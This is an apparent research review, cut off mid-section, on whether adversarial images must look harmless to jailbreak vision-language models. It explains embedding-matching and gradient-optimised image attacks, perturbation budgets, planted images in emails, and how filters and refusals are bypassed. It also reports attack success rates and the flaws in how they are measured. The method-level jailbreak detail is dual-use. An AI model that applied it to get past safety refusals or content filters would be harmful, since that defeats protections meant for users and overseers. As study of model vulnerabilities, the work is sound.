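# Do adversarial images have to look benign to jailbreak vision-language models?

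## How vision-language models read images and refuse requests

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Most VLMs refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets them to help anyway. Does an image have to look harmless to work as part of a jailbreak? If so, is that because the model would otherwise refuse, or only because a person or filter inspecting the image would otherwise block it before it reaches the model?

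The published evidence is mixed. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) hid harmful content in harmless-looking pictures, and the models often gave harmful answers. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that openly harmful photographs drew harmful answers more often than blank images did. If an undisguised picture can weaken refusals, the disguise may be meant for someone other than the model. Judging this requires knowing how a VLM processes an image and where its refusals come from.

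### From pixels to an answer

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google. The model takes in an image as a grid of 896 by 896 pixels. Its vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, and the encoder produces one vector for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. A projection layer then converts each one to the width of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 256 vectors, called visual tokens, go into the prompt alongside the text, and the language model writes its answer.

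From that point on, the image has no special status. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it. (An embedding is the vector, or set of vectors, by which a model represents an image or a text.) Li and colleagues compress the whole path into one line, which with slightly different letters reads:

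y = f([W · E(image), text])

The vision encoder E turns the image into a set of vectors, E(image). W is the projection layer. The square brackets mean that the projected image vectors and the text of the request form a single sequence. The language model f takes that sequence and returns the answer, y.

In this formula, f receives an image only as the output of E. If E gives the same output for two images, f can't distinguish them, however different they look to a person. So a person can infer very little about what f receives from how harmless an image looks.

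The formula simplifies some current models. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of its encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so the language model receives more than the encoder's final output. A few models have no encoder (E) at all. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most modern systems still build on a pretrained encoder, but they also study encoder-free models, which feed lightly processed patches straight into the language model, where the early layers do the encoder's work. A model trained on pictures and text together from the start can still have an encoder, as Qwen3.5 does according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

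### Two things called alignment

In the literature, "alignment" refers to two almost unrelated kinds of training, which causes a lot of confusion about disguised images.

Representation alignment places matching images and texts near each other in embedding space. The training of CLIP, the encoder in many early VLMs, pulled the vector for a photograph towards the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. SigLIP, the encoder in Gemma 3, uses a different loss function for the same purpose, which *Firebolt-VL* (2026) calls "image–text alignment". The Qwen team calls the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training "Vision-Language Alignment". This stage adjusts only the projection layers, using about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data. An encoder works as intended when it places a photograph of a weapon close to the word "weapon", and none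 of this training teaches a model to refuse requests.

Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and developers have mostly applied it to the language model. Li and colleagues explain that language models learn to refuse harmful text from human preference data, and that a VLM built on such a model inherits this defence for text while its image input stays exposed. Their figures only roughly support the claim that the text defence is inherited. On harmful requests without images, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 26.13% of the time, compared with 28.93% for its underlying language model. For MiniGPT-v2, the rate was 8.67%, compared with 0.13% for its underlying language model, so adding vision can undo some of the refusal training even when a request contains no image.

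An ordinary encoder usually has no refusal behaviour of its own, because it outputs vectors rather than sentences. The encoder may therefore have no safety barrier for a disguised image to get past, and what limited barrier there is lies in f.

Research on the inner workings of these models is consistent with this. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews work showing that refusal corresponds, at least approximately, to a direction in the language model's internal activations, although later studies found several such directions rather than one. Developers can also add refusal training after vision is in place. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Gatys and Palaskar (2026) gave five VLMs 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair phrased the same request as a question and as an instruction to mark something in the image with a point or a box. Refusal rates were 31 to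 59 percentage points lower for the marking version, depending on the subject area. Further safety training closed much of that gap in the two models they report on, and it moved harmful requests towards each model's refusal direction while leaving benign requests roughly where they were. The original refusal training evidently had not carried over well to a new form of output, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to carry over to a new form of input.

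The image still affects whether the model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching an empty picture to a request clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. This happened even when the image came after the request and so could not have changed how the model processed the words, which suggests that the picture acts on the final choice between refusing and answering. A visibly harmful picture could plausibly push that choice either way, so its effect has to be tested.

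Encoders that have had safety training are an exception. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP to embed unsafe images near comparable safe ones, while leaving the embeddings of safe images unchanged. They put the new encoder into a version of LLaVA and asked for captions of 1,000 unsafe real images from each of three sources. The share of harmful captions fell from 58.6% to 12.5% on a set containing nudity and sexual content, and from 8.8% to 2.5% on a set covering a broader range of unsafe scenes. The encoder gives the language model a milder representation of the image but does not refuse anything, and the experiment did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

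This kind of retraining can reduce general performance. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) attributes significant losses to earlier methods that forced unsafe concepts towards fixed safe targets, and recovers up to 8.0% in accuracy by moving each concept only as far as its nearest safe neighbour. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) trains the encoder to keep safe and unsafe content in separate regions without erasing either, so the encoder can also serve as a classifier. In a VLM with an encoder like these, an openly harmful image might well lose its effect during encoding, and disguising the image could help it get past the encoder. The early VLMs used in much of the jailbreak literature, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, had no such encoder.

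### Optimised images, budgets and access

An optimised image is one whose pixels someone has adjusted by gradient descent to change a model's behaviour. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect some target, such as the probability of a given answer, and repeatedly makes small changes that move the target in the desired direction. This is easier with images than with text because pixel values vary almost continuously, while words are discrete.

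The difference between the starting image x and the altered image x′ is an adversarial perturbation. Researchers often cap it with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon):

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Mathematicians call this a bound in the ℓ∞ norm. It limits the largest single change, however many pixels change. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), for instance, sets ε at 16/255. A standard image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 16/255 therefore lets each colour value move by at most 16 steps, or about 6% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A blue value of 250 can drop to 234 but can rise only to 255, the maximum.

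The budget only keeps the altered picture close to the original. An altered photograph of a garden still looks like a garden, perhaps a slightly grainy one, and an altered photograph of a stabbing still shows a stabbing. The formula for the VLM doesn't require a budget. The experimenter chooses it, usually because somebody might look at the image. Without a budget, the only limit is that each value must stay between 0 and 1, and the result may look like coloured noise.

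Computing gradients requires access to the network. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues, sorts attacks by how much access they need. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the whole model, including its internal activations and gradients. Gray-box access lies in between, and for VLMs it often means having the encoder but not the language model. Many VLMs were built with a public encoder such as CLIP that was kept frozen, which allowed the 2023 embedding-matching study to use the encoder alone. Newer training methods make this approach somewhat less effective. The Qwen team trains the encoder, the projection layers and the language model together after the first stage, so the encoder in the finished model is no longer the public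 one.

An attacker without access to the target model can build an input on another model and try it on the target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a transfer attack. In a direct attack, the two models are the same. A successful direct attack shows that the model has a weakness, but not that the same image would affect a model with a different encoder.

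### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered with harmful help. For N requests with answers y₁ to y_N, and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise:

ASR = (J(y₁) + … + J(y_N)) / N

The arithmetic is simple, but choosing J, the judge of each answer, is difficult. Shayegani and colleagues used three human annotators. Li and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human ratings of harmful text. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success.

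An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested text-only models and found that one attack, which relied on translation, scored 96.0% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one of the three models, 31 had only translated the request back into English. A search for refusal phrases counts these answers as successes because they contain nothing like "I cannot help".

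Even a respectable judge can invent a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which both systems truly give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of answers from each. The expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the measured rate is 0.60. With 0.76 and 0.16, it is 0.46. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, and would be wrong.

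Measured success rates also depend on the number of attempts, because some studies count a request as answered if any one of many tries succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. One study used 392 responses per request, and Chouldechova and colleagues criticise it for comparing its result with a single-try rate.

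The score also depends on which requests are tested. One of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts examined in the same critique is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure. In *MMJailBench*, Qwen3-VL-8B has an ASR of 37.56% on cyber abuse and 4.71% on sexual content, so a different mix of topics would give the same model a different score.

Attack success rates also change quickly between model versions, and they don't always fall. On the same 16,320 test cases with the same judge, Wang and colleagues measured 59.48% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19.84% for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B. But the rate rose from 72.22% for GLM-4.1V-9B to 78.38% for the newer and larger GLM-4.6V. GPT-5's rate was 2.17%. A high rate against a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence about the models people use now.

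Comparisons within a single experiment are the useful ones for deciding whether adversarial images have to look benign, because only the picture changes while the model, requests, judge and number of attempts stay fixed. Judge error can distort even these comparisons. A judge that mistakes a plain description of a violent photograph for harmful help would raise the score of violent photographs but not of blank images.

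## What "benign-looking" and "harmful-looking" mean

Comparing two images within one experiment helps only if it is clear how they differ. Researchers call an image "benign-looking" for at least four different reasons and "harmful-looking" for at least three. Under the broadest usable definitions, an image is benign-looking if a human viewer sees nothing harmful in it, and harmful-looking if the viewer sees harmful objects, acts or text.

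### Four ways to look harmless

In the strictest sense, a benign-looking image is a photograph altered so slightly that a viewer can't tell it from the original. This usage comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach for some of their optimised images, changing a photograph of a panda within a perturbation budget. They made others from random noise, with no budget. Those images don't look like photographs, but they don't look harmful either.

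Shayegani and colleagues use "benign-looking" more loosely. They optimise an image so that its embedding nearly matches that of a harmful target picture, and the image has to look different from the target. It can start as noise, a white background or an ordinary picture. A field of coloured speckle counts as benign-looking because a viewer wouldn't recognise the target in it.

A picture can also look benign because its subject is ordinary, such as a dog or an office. The panda photograph looks benign in this sense but the noise doesn't, so an experiment that uses only noise doesn't test everyday pictures, even though both are called benign.

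The remaining usage covers pictures that are harmless alone but harmful together with their text. For example, a photograph of a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia is harmless, and so is a question about whether mixing two products cleans better. But if a model sees both and answers yes, someone could be poisoned. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark, labels such pairs "composite-unsafe" and separates them from pairs in which the image, the text or both are harmful on their own. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) extends the idea to several pictures that become harmful only in combination, and collects 1,434 unsafe examples. Its annotators also found unsafe combinations among items sampled from two existing multi-image benchmarks, so this kind of harm can arise without anyone hiding harmful content.

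Composite pairs are weak evidence about disguise because the encoder correctly represents the picture, such as a bleach bottle, but the model fails to infer what the picture and the question mean together.

In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), "benign" describes the text, not the image. Earlier methods optimised an image to make the model continue a sentence that was already toxic. The paper's method starts from a harmless sentence, so the image alone has to overcome the safety alignment. The results are therefore not evidence about whether the image has to look harmless.

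### Three ways to look harmful

Some harmful-looking pictures show generic violence or contraband, with no particular link to the request. For example, *Innocence in the Crossfire* (Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) compares scenes of bloodshed, domestic violence, illegal drugs, firearms and pornography, along with hateful memes that can pass for jokes, with pictures of animals, birds and flowers.

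Other pictures show the subject of the request, such as a firearm next to a question about firearms. These pictures are relevant as well as harmful-looking, where relevance is how closely an image's visible content matches the subject of the request. If the firearm weakens refusals and a blank square doesn't, either property could be responsible. A photograph of bloodshed attached to a question about tax fraud would be harmful-looking without being relevant.

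The harm can also be written out, as words displayed in the picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts one such benchmark, FigStep, in the class "safe text, unsafe image", since the typed instruction is mild and the picture carries the harmful request. Here the model has to read the picture before it can refuse or comply. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second success rate, which leaves out the cases where the model misunderstood the input:

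conditional ASR = successes / (N − misunderstood inputs)

Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 displayed requests and gives harmful help with 30 of the other 80. Its ordinary attack success rate is 30%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it read correctly, is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ordinary rate can make a model that reads poorly seem better aligned than it is, because it counts misread requests as failed attacks.

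An image meant to show harm may not look harmful. *Dressed in Authority* (2026) reports that 70.2% of the images in a generated safety dataset were too ambiguous to express the intended harm.

Poppi and colleagues met the same problem while building training data for their safety-trained encoder. Their pipeline rewrote ordinary captions around a harmful concept and generated a picture from each new caption. Classifiers then labelled the captions and pictures separately. They labelled both unsafe in 52.3% of the pairs, and only the caption unsafe in another 30.5%. So more than a third of the pictures generated from unsafe captions were labelled safe. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. Conversely, a harmless caption about an operating room can produce disturbing surgical images.

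The labels are also uncertain. When people checked 1,000 of these pairs, they agreed with the classifiers on only 81% of the images. An experiment that takes its "harmful" images straight from a generator may therefore include many that viewers wouldn't consider harmful. This would tend to shrink any measured difference between harmful and harmless images.

### What a person sees and what the encoder represents

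A disguised image looks safe but has an unsafe embedding, so a single label of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot describe it. Labeling appearance and embedding separately gives four combinations.

| | Encoder represents nothing harmful | Encoder represents harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Person sees nothing harmful** | An ordinary photograph of a garden | An optimised image that looks like speckle but has nearly the embedding of a hidden harmful picture |
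| **Person sees harm** | A violent picture passed through an encoder retrained to give it the embedding of a safe one | An undisguised photograph of a weapon, passed through an ordinary encoder |

"Represents harm" is shorthand for an embedding that lies close to those of openly harmful pictures.

The lower-left cell is the least familiar. Poppi and colleagues define their ideal encoder by imagining an operation c that removes the harmful content from an image x. With E as the retrained encoder and E₀ as the original one, they want

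E(x) ≈ E₀(c(x))

so that the language model receives roughly what it would have received for a cleaned-up picture. No such operation c exists, so in training a real, safe picture of a similar scene takes the place of c(x).

The cleanest test of disguise compares the upper and lower cells in the table's right-hand column, using the same harmful content with and without a disguise. Comparing an openly harmful photograph with a blank image moves from the lower right to the upper left, so it changes both what a person sees and what the encoder represents. That comparison can show that harmful content weakens refusals, or that a model will answer even when the image isn't disguised, but not whether a disguised version would have worked better.

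### Who has to be deceived

Up to five people and systems could come between an image and a harmful answer: the user, a human reviewer, a moderation filter, the vision encoder and the language model. A moderation filter is a separate classifier that can block an input before it reaches the model or an output before it reaches the user. Only the user and the reviewer see the picture in the ordinary sense.

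A filter may respond to something no person would notice. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, describe a detector that splits an image into two regions and calculates the entropy of the pixel values in each:

entropy = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the share of pixels in the region with brightness v. Entropy is zero if every pixel has the same brightness and highest if all brightness levels are equally common. The detector tries several ways of splitting the image into two regions and uses the largest entropy gap between them to classify the image. The reasoning is that altering part of a picture probably makes the two entropies less equal. The calculation doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so an unaltered photograph of a murder could pass, and a harmless poster with a plain strip of text under a busy illustration could fail. Filters that look for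 nudity or violence would probably reject the photograph and accept the poster.

Inside the VLM, only the language model could need deceiving, since an ordinary encoder refuses nothing.

Whether the user has to be deceived depends on who the attacker is. In the setting that Qi and colleagues study, the attacker is the user, who submits both the image and a harmful request. Qi and colleagues point out that the changes to the image are then "not necessarily imperceptible", and that defences which assume small changes no longer apply. They also note that nobody can impose a filter on a model that attackers run on their own machines. In that case there is nobody else to deceive, and the image's appearance can matter only through its effect on the model.

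The situation is different when a third party plants the image. Shayegani and colleagues describe an innocent user who picks up a doctored picture from an email attachment, a website or a social media sticker, and then asks the model for something ordinary. They tested requests for a cover letter, a message about groceries and an email asking for a day off, and counted how often the answer included the content hidden in the picture across 1,350 queries. On average, it did so 75% to 81% of the time for LLaVA, depending on the type of hidden target, and 36% to 42% of the time for LLaMA-Adapter V2, which is worse at understanding images.

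This attack does need a harmless-looking image, because a user who sees a picture of a bomb in an email is unlikely to pass it on to an assistant. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote. It didn't test whether real users would have found the pictures odd, and a sticker made of noise would look strange.

### Imperceptibility as a research convention

Both the idea that adversarial images should be hard to notice and the objection to it are older than VLMs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed work on defending classifiers against small changes and found roughly the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small amount. They then asked which real attackers face such a limit, and sorted the possibilities into five sets of rules.

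| Rules | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that beats face recognition without alerting the guards |
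| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a required payload | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing example resembles a user jailbreaking a model. Viewers of the pirated stream are on the pirate's side, and they'll put up with cropping or an ugly border as long as they can see the fight. A user who wants a forbidden answer will put up with an ugly picture for the same reason. If that user runs the model privately, the last row of the table applies. The planted image falls under "non-suspicious input", a much looser requirement than an undetectable change.

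Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that the usual budgets measure what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most images it counts as a large change because so many pixel values differ. A defence built for small changes may also do nothing against large ones. When they altered only the background in a standard set of handwritten digits, leaving every digit perfectly readable, the accuracy of a classifier with the leading defence fell to 0%. They also note that someone could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over.

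In reply, the same paper explains that the small-change problem, which co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped set up in earlier work, was intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A small enough change can't alter the correct label, so researchers can score the result without asking anyone to look at the picture. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such work can be useful basic research on neural networks. The hope was that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack, but the paper concedes that they mostly haven't. Even evaluation proved harder than expected, and researchers later showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

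For VLMs, a small perturbation budget is a good experimental control because it holds the visible content nearly constant. If a model refuses a request paired with an image of a panda but complies when the image is an almost identical panda, the subject of the picture can't explain the difference. Attackers don't have to stay within such a budget, though the convention persists. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), for example, still lists visible perturbations among the shortcomings of earlier jailbreaks.

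### Hard cases

Pure noise is benign-looking by the viewer's definition, since it shows nothing harmful, but it is also suspicious, and a reviewer might well ask why anyone had uploaded it. The detector from Kao and colleagues, which they designed for pictures without added noise, would probably let it through because random noise has much the same entropy everywhere. Noise can also fall in either column of the table of what a person sees and what the encoder represents, because freshly generated random pixels and an optimised image may look alike to a person but have very different embeddings.

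A picture of a kitchen knife shows an everyday object, so it looks benign whatever text comes with it. The picture and text are harmless together if the request is for help chopping onions, but the same picture is highly relevant to a harmful request if the user wants help hurting someone. A weapon-detection filter may flag the picture in both cases.

A picture of a forged permit counts as benign-looking because a viewer sees a form and a stamp. The harm comes from the fact that nobody issued the permit, which the picture doesn't show. The identity credentials and authorisation documents among Wang and colleagues' test images also count as benign-looking. These pictures display text, but the text isn't harmful.

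A news photograph of violence is harmful-looking because it shows a harmful act, although publishing it may be lawful and even admirable. The definition covers only visible content, not the intentions of whoever took or sent the picture. Some cases are still borderline. For example, Nandi and colleagues filed a picture of a bruised arm under physical assault, but their own description allows for a medical cause.

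### Three claims to test

The idea that adversarial images have to look benign can now be split into three claims:

1. The model itself requires a benign surface.
2. Outside inspection, by a person or a filter, requires a benign surface.
3. A harmful surface works better than a benign one when nothing inspects the image.

One openly harmful picture that reliably draws harmful answers would refute the strict claim that an image must look benign to jailbreak the model. A weaker claim is that a disguised image succeeds more often than an open one with the same content. This can't be true for a model that receives only the encoder's output if the two images produce identical outputs. It could be true if the outputs are only similar, and the disguised image conveys the harmful subject without whatever in the open picture would have prompted a refusal. A safety-trained encoder could also make the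 disguised image more likely to succeed.

The weaker version conflicts with the claim that harmful-looking images work better if both claims concern the same model and the same pair of images. Both are false if appearance makes no difference. "Better" also depends on the comparison, since a harmful photograph might work better than a blank square but worse than a disguised image.

The claim about outside inspection could be true under any of these outcomes. Testing it requires an experiment with a reviewer or filter in place, because an attack success rate measured on the model alone is not evidence for or against it.

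## Optimised images and the cost of a harmless surface

Making an optimised image look harmless rules out pixel changes that might make it more effective. Experimenters can loosen this restriction to gather evidence on whether the model itself requires a benign appearance. If it does, images that no longer look benign should be less effective. They should be equally or more effective if only an outside inspector requires that appearance. Most experiments on this question date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced.

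### Hiding a harmful picture

Shayegani and colleagues match the embedding of an altered image x′ to that of a harmful target t. With E as the encoder, the objective is

minimise ‖E(x′) − E(t)‖

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two embeddings. Nothing in this formula concerns appearance, and the published algorithm has no perturbation budget. The finished image looks harmless because it started that way, and because an ordinary encoder gives nearly the same embedding to many pictures that look nothing alike. The text that goes with the image is vague, so the model has to take the subject of the request from the picture.

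The experiment compared four kinds of target. One was harmful text, which CLIP's text encoder turned into a vector. The other three were pictures: one of written words, one of harmful objects, and one of both together. For each of eight prohibited subjects, such as violence and self-harm, the team made eight images and paired each with two generic requests. They ran every pair 25 times on two models, which makes 6,400 queries in all. These are the average success rates:

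| Hidden target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of harmful objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of words and objects | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Three annotators judged the answers without seeing the images, and they agreed closely. The paper calls them volunteers in one place, but its appendix says the authors did all the labelling. An answer that only described a dangerous object didn't count as a success. Repeated runs make the sample look larger than it is. If the eight images per subject were split evenly among the four kinds of target, each kind had only two, and running the same image 25 times is little help in predicting how a third would do.

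Despite CLIP's training, image and text vectors still occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues speculate that text targets failed almost completely because an image optimised towards a text vector ends up far from the region where real images lie, so the language model can't make sense of it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results, since harmful words worked as a target once they appeared in a picture. It also suggests that the disguised images succeeded by imitating the embeddings of openly harmful ones.

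The experiment shows that a picture can hide harmful content from a viewer and still jailbreak the model. But the tables give no success rate for the target pictures shown openly, so the experiment can't show that hiding is necessary or that a hidden picture works better than an open one.

The paper's reasoning implies that disguising the target image brings no advantage inside the model, because if LLaVA processes the disguised image as if it were the target, the undisguised target would have worked equally well. The appendix has a few individual examples of LLaVA doing this. In one, it answered a series of questions about a disguised picture of a man on a bicycle as if it had been given the original. The paper's stated reason for the disguise is that people or automatic filters could detect an undisguised target.

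A side experiment on written instructions comes closest to comparing open and hidden content. Shayegani and colleagues hid four different instructions in images and asked the models to read the text. With ordinary random sampling, LLaVA both read and followed the hidden instruction in 0% to 21% of tries, depending on the instruction. The researchers add that models often read an openly displayed instruction correctly but don't follow it, because they were trained to describe pictures. They give no count for the open version, but hiding the instruction was evidently not the only obstacle to getting the models to follow it.

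### Loosening the budget

Qi and colleagues adjusted an image, without using a target picture, to make the model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences, then attached the image to other requests. They made three versions from the panda photograph, each with a different perturbation budget, and one from random noise with no limit on the perturbation.

Their largest test used 1,225 sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective API, an automatic classifier, flagged for at least one kind of toxic content.

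| Model under attack | Unaltered photograph | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA | 9.2 | 30.3 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 50.6 |

The tightest budget clearly weakened the attack on MiniGPT-4 and on LLaVA, where it scored 22 percentage points lower than the next budget. It had no visible effect of this kind on InstructBLIP, where the image optimised without a budget did worst of the four, although the differences there are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Removing the budget did not beat the best budgeted image on any of the three models.

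Producing toxic continuations is different from helping with harmful requests, so Qi and colleagues also had MiniGPT-4 answer 40 harmful instructions ten times each and checked the answers by hand. For disinformation, the success rate rose each time the limit on changes to the image was loosened, from 48.9% with the unaltered photograph to 58.9%, 74.4% and 84.4% with the three budgets, and 91.1% with no limit. Identity attacks followed the same pattern. For violence and crime, the rate peaked at 87.3% with the middle budget and was 84.0% with no limit. For the fourth category, hostility to humanity as a whole, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, fell to 53.3% and rose again to 63.3%. Those percentages fit a category of just 30 answers, in which the fall would amount to six answers.

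The images in the last column of the table differ from the others in two ways, because they had no budget and started from noise instead of a photograph. The error margins cover repeated sampling of answers, and Qi and colleagues don't report optimising several images for each budget, so some of the differences may be due to a single image that happened to work unusually well or badly.

None of these images looks harmful, either, so the comparison measures only how much less effective an attack is when its image must look like an ordinary photograph. Optimising an image of a stabbing within the same budgets would have tested whether a harmful appearance also makes a difference.

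### Why more freedom may not help

In theory, removing a restriction can't make the best available image worse. Write L(x) for the loss, the number that the optimisation tries to make small. For Qi and colleagues, a low loss means that the 66 sentences have become likely. Let S be the set of images within the budget and A the set of all possible images. Every image in S is also in A, so

(lowest L in A) ≤ (lowest L in S)

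This concerns the best possible image, which gradient descent doesn't reliably find. It can stop at an image that no small change improves, even if a far better one exists. A run that starts from noise may therefore end with a worse image than a run that starts from a picture of a panda.

Even a lower loss does not necessarily mean a higher success rate, because the loss is measured on the 66 training sentences and the success rate on other requests, such as those for disinformation or instructions for a crime. Suppose the best image within the budget reaches a loss of 0.8 and an image outside it reaches 0.5. The second image makes the model more likely to produce the training sentences, but this improvement may be specific to their exact wording. Also, once an image has removed nearly all refusals, lowering the loss further can do little to raise the success rate.

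The choice of training text can make a large difference by itself. With LLaVA-1.5, Kim and colleagues measured a success rate of 16.9% with a clean image, 25.5% with an image optimised to continue toxic text, and 58.6% with one optimised to answer harmless text with toxic words. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues reran the method of Qi and colleagues on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The success rate on 315 harmful requests fell from 18.41% with no attack to 0.95% with the optimised image, even though they had optimised the image for that same model. The method was a rival to their own, so they had little incentive to tune it. Still, an image that reliably draws insults from a model can be useless for getting harmful help from it.

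Qi and colleagues also tested a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to restore a clean version, to try to remove the adversarial pattern. They used three noise levels. On MiniGPT-4, the average toxicity after this treatment was about 45% for images with the tightest budget, 39% and 35% for the looser ones, and 33% for images with no budget. The unaltered photograph scored 34.8% without any treatment. The images closest to a real photograph were therefore the least effective before the treatment but the most effective after it. This is only a hint that looking natural can help against some defences, because the experiment wasn't designed to test this and the restored images probably looked different from each other.

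### Penalising visible change

In their method, JaiLIP, Mia and Amini replace the perturbation budget with a price on visible change. Their objective is to minimise

mean squared pixel change + c × attack loss

where the attack loss again measures how unlikely the model is to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences, and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to the original picture. A few large changes are possible if they reduce the attack loss enough to be worth their price.

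The JaiLIP paper compared its method with a clean image and with images made under the three budgets that Qi and colleagues used, on the same toxicity test. On BLIP-2, the share of flagged continuations was 33.7% with the clean image, 61.5% to 64.0% with the budgeted images, and 69.2% with JaiLIP. On MiniGPT-4, the shares were 28.0%, 48.5% to 57.1%, and 66.4%. On both models, the middle budget of 32/255 produced a higher share than either the tighter or the looser one, which agrees with the earlier finding that loosening the budget stops helping fairly soon.

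Mia and Amini describe their images as imperceptible, but their own measurements contradict this. They report two standard scores of how similar an altered picture is to its original, SSIM and LPIPS. Identical pictures score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

| BLIP-2 image | SSIM (higher is more similar) | LPIPS (lower is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| JaiLIP | 0.474 | 0.628 |
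| ε = 32/255 | 0.313 | 0.660 |
| ε = 64/255 | 0.131 | 0.851 |

By both scores, the JaiLIP image differs more from the original than the image with the tightest budget does. No human viewers took part. JaiLIP appears to have had more effect than the 32/255 image with somewhat less visible change, a real improvement but a smaller one than the paper claims.

The comparison also can't show whether penalising visible change weakens the attack. Testing that would require running Mia and Amini's optimisation with and without the penalty. They compared it with a different optimisation procedure instead, so the gain may come from the change in procedure.

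A second test used 150 questions about transport, with GPT-5 judging the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 30.00% to 75.33% on BLIP-2 and from 46.67% to 84.67% on MiniGPT-4. The only control was a clean image. In the one pair of answers the paper prints, BLIP-2 repeated the question when given the clean image. That counts as safe but isn't a refusal, and if a model fails to answer because it lacks the ability, there is little safety alignment to overcome.

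### The starting picture

Budgets and penalties keep an image close to its starting picture, which is chosen separately. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) varied the starting picture in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*. They compared blank images, 12 fixed pictures unrelated to any request, and pictures generated to match the request's subject, keeping the other settings the same. They tested these on MiniGPT-4 and a version of LLaVA, using requests about hate speech and fraud.

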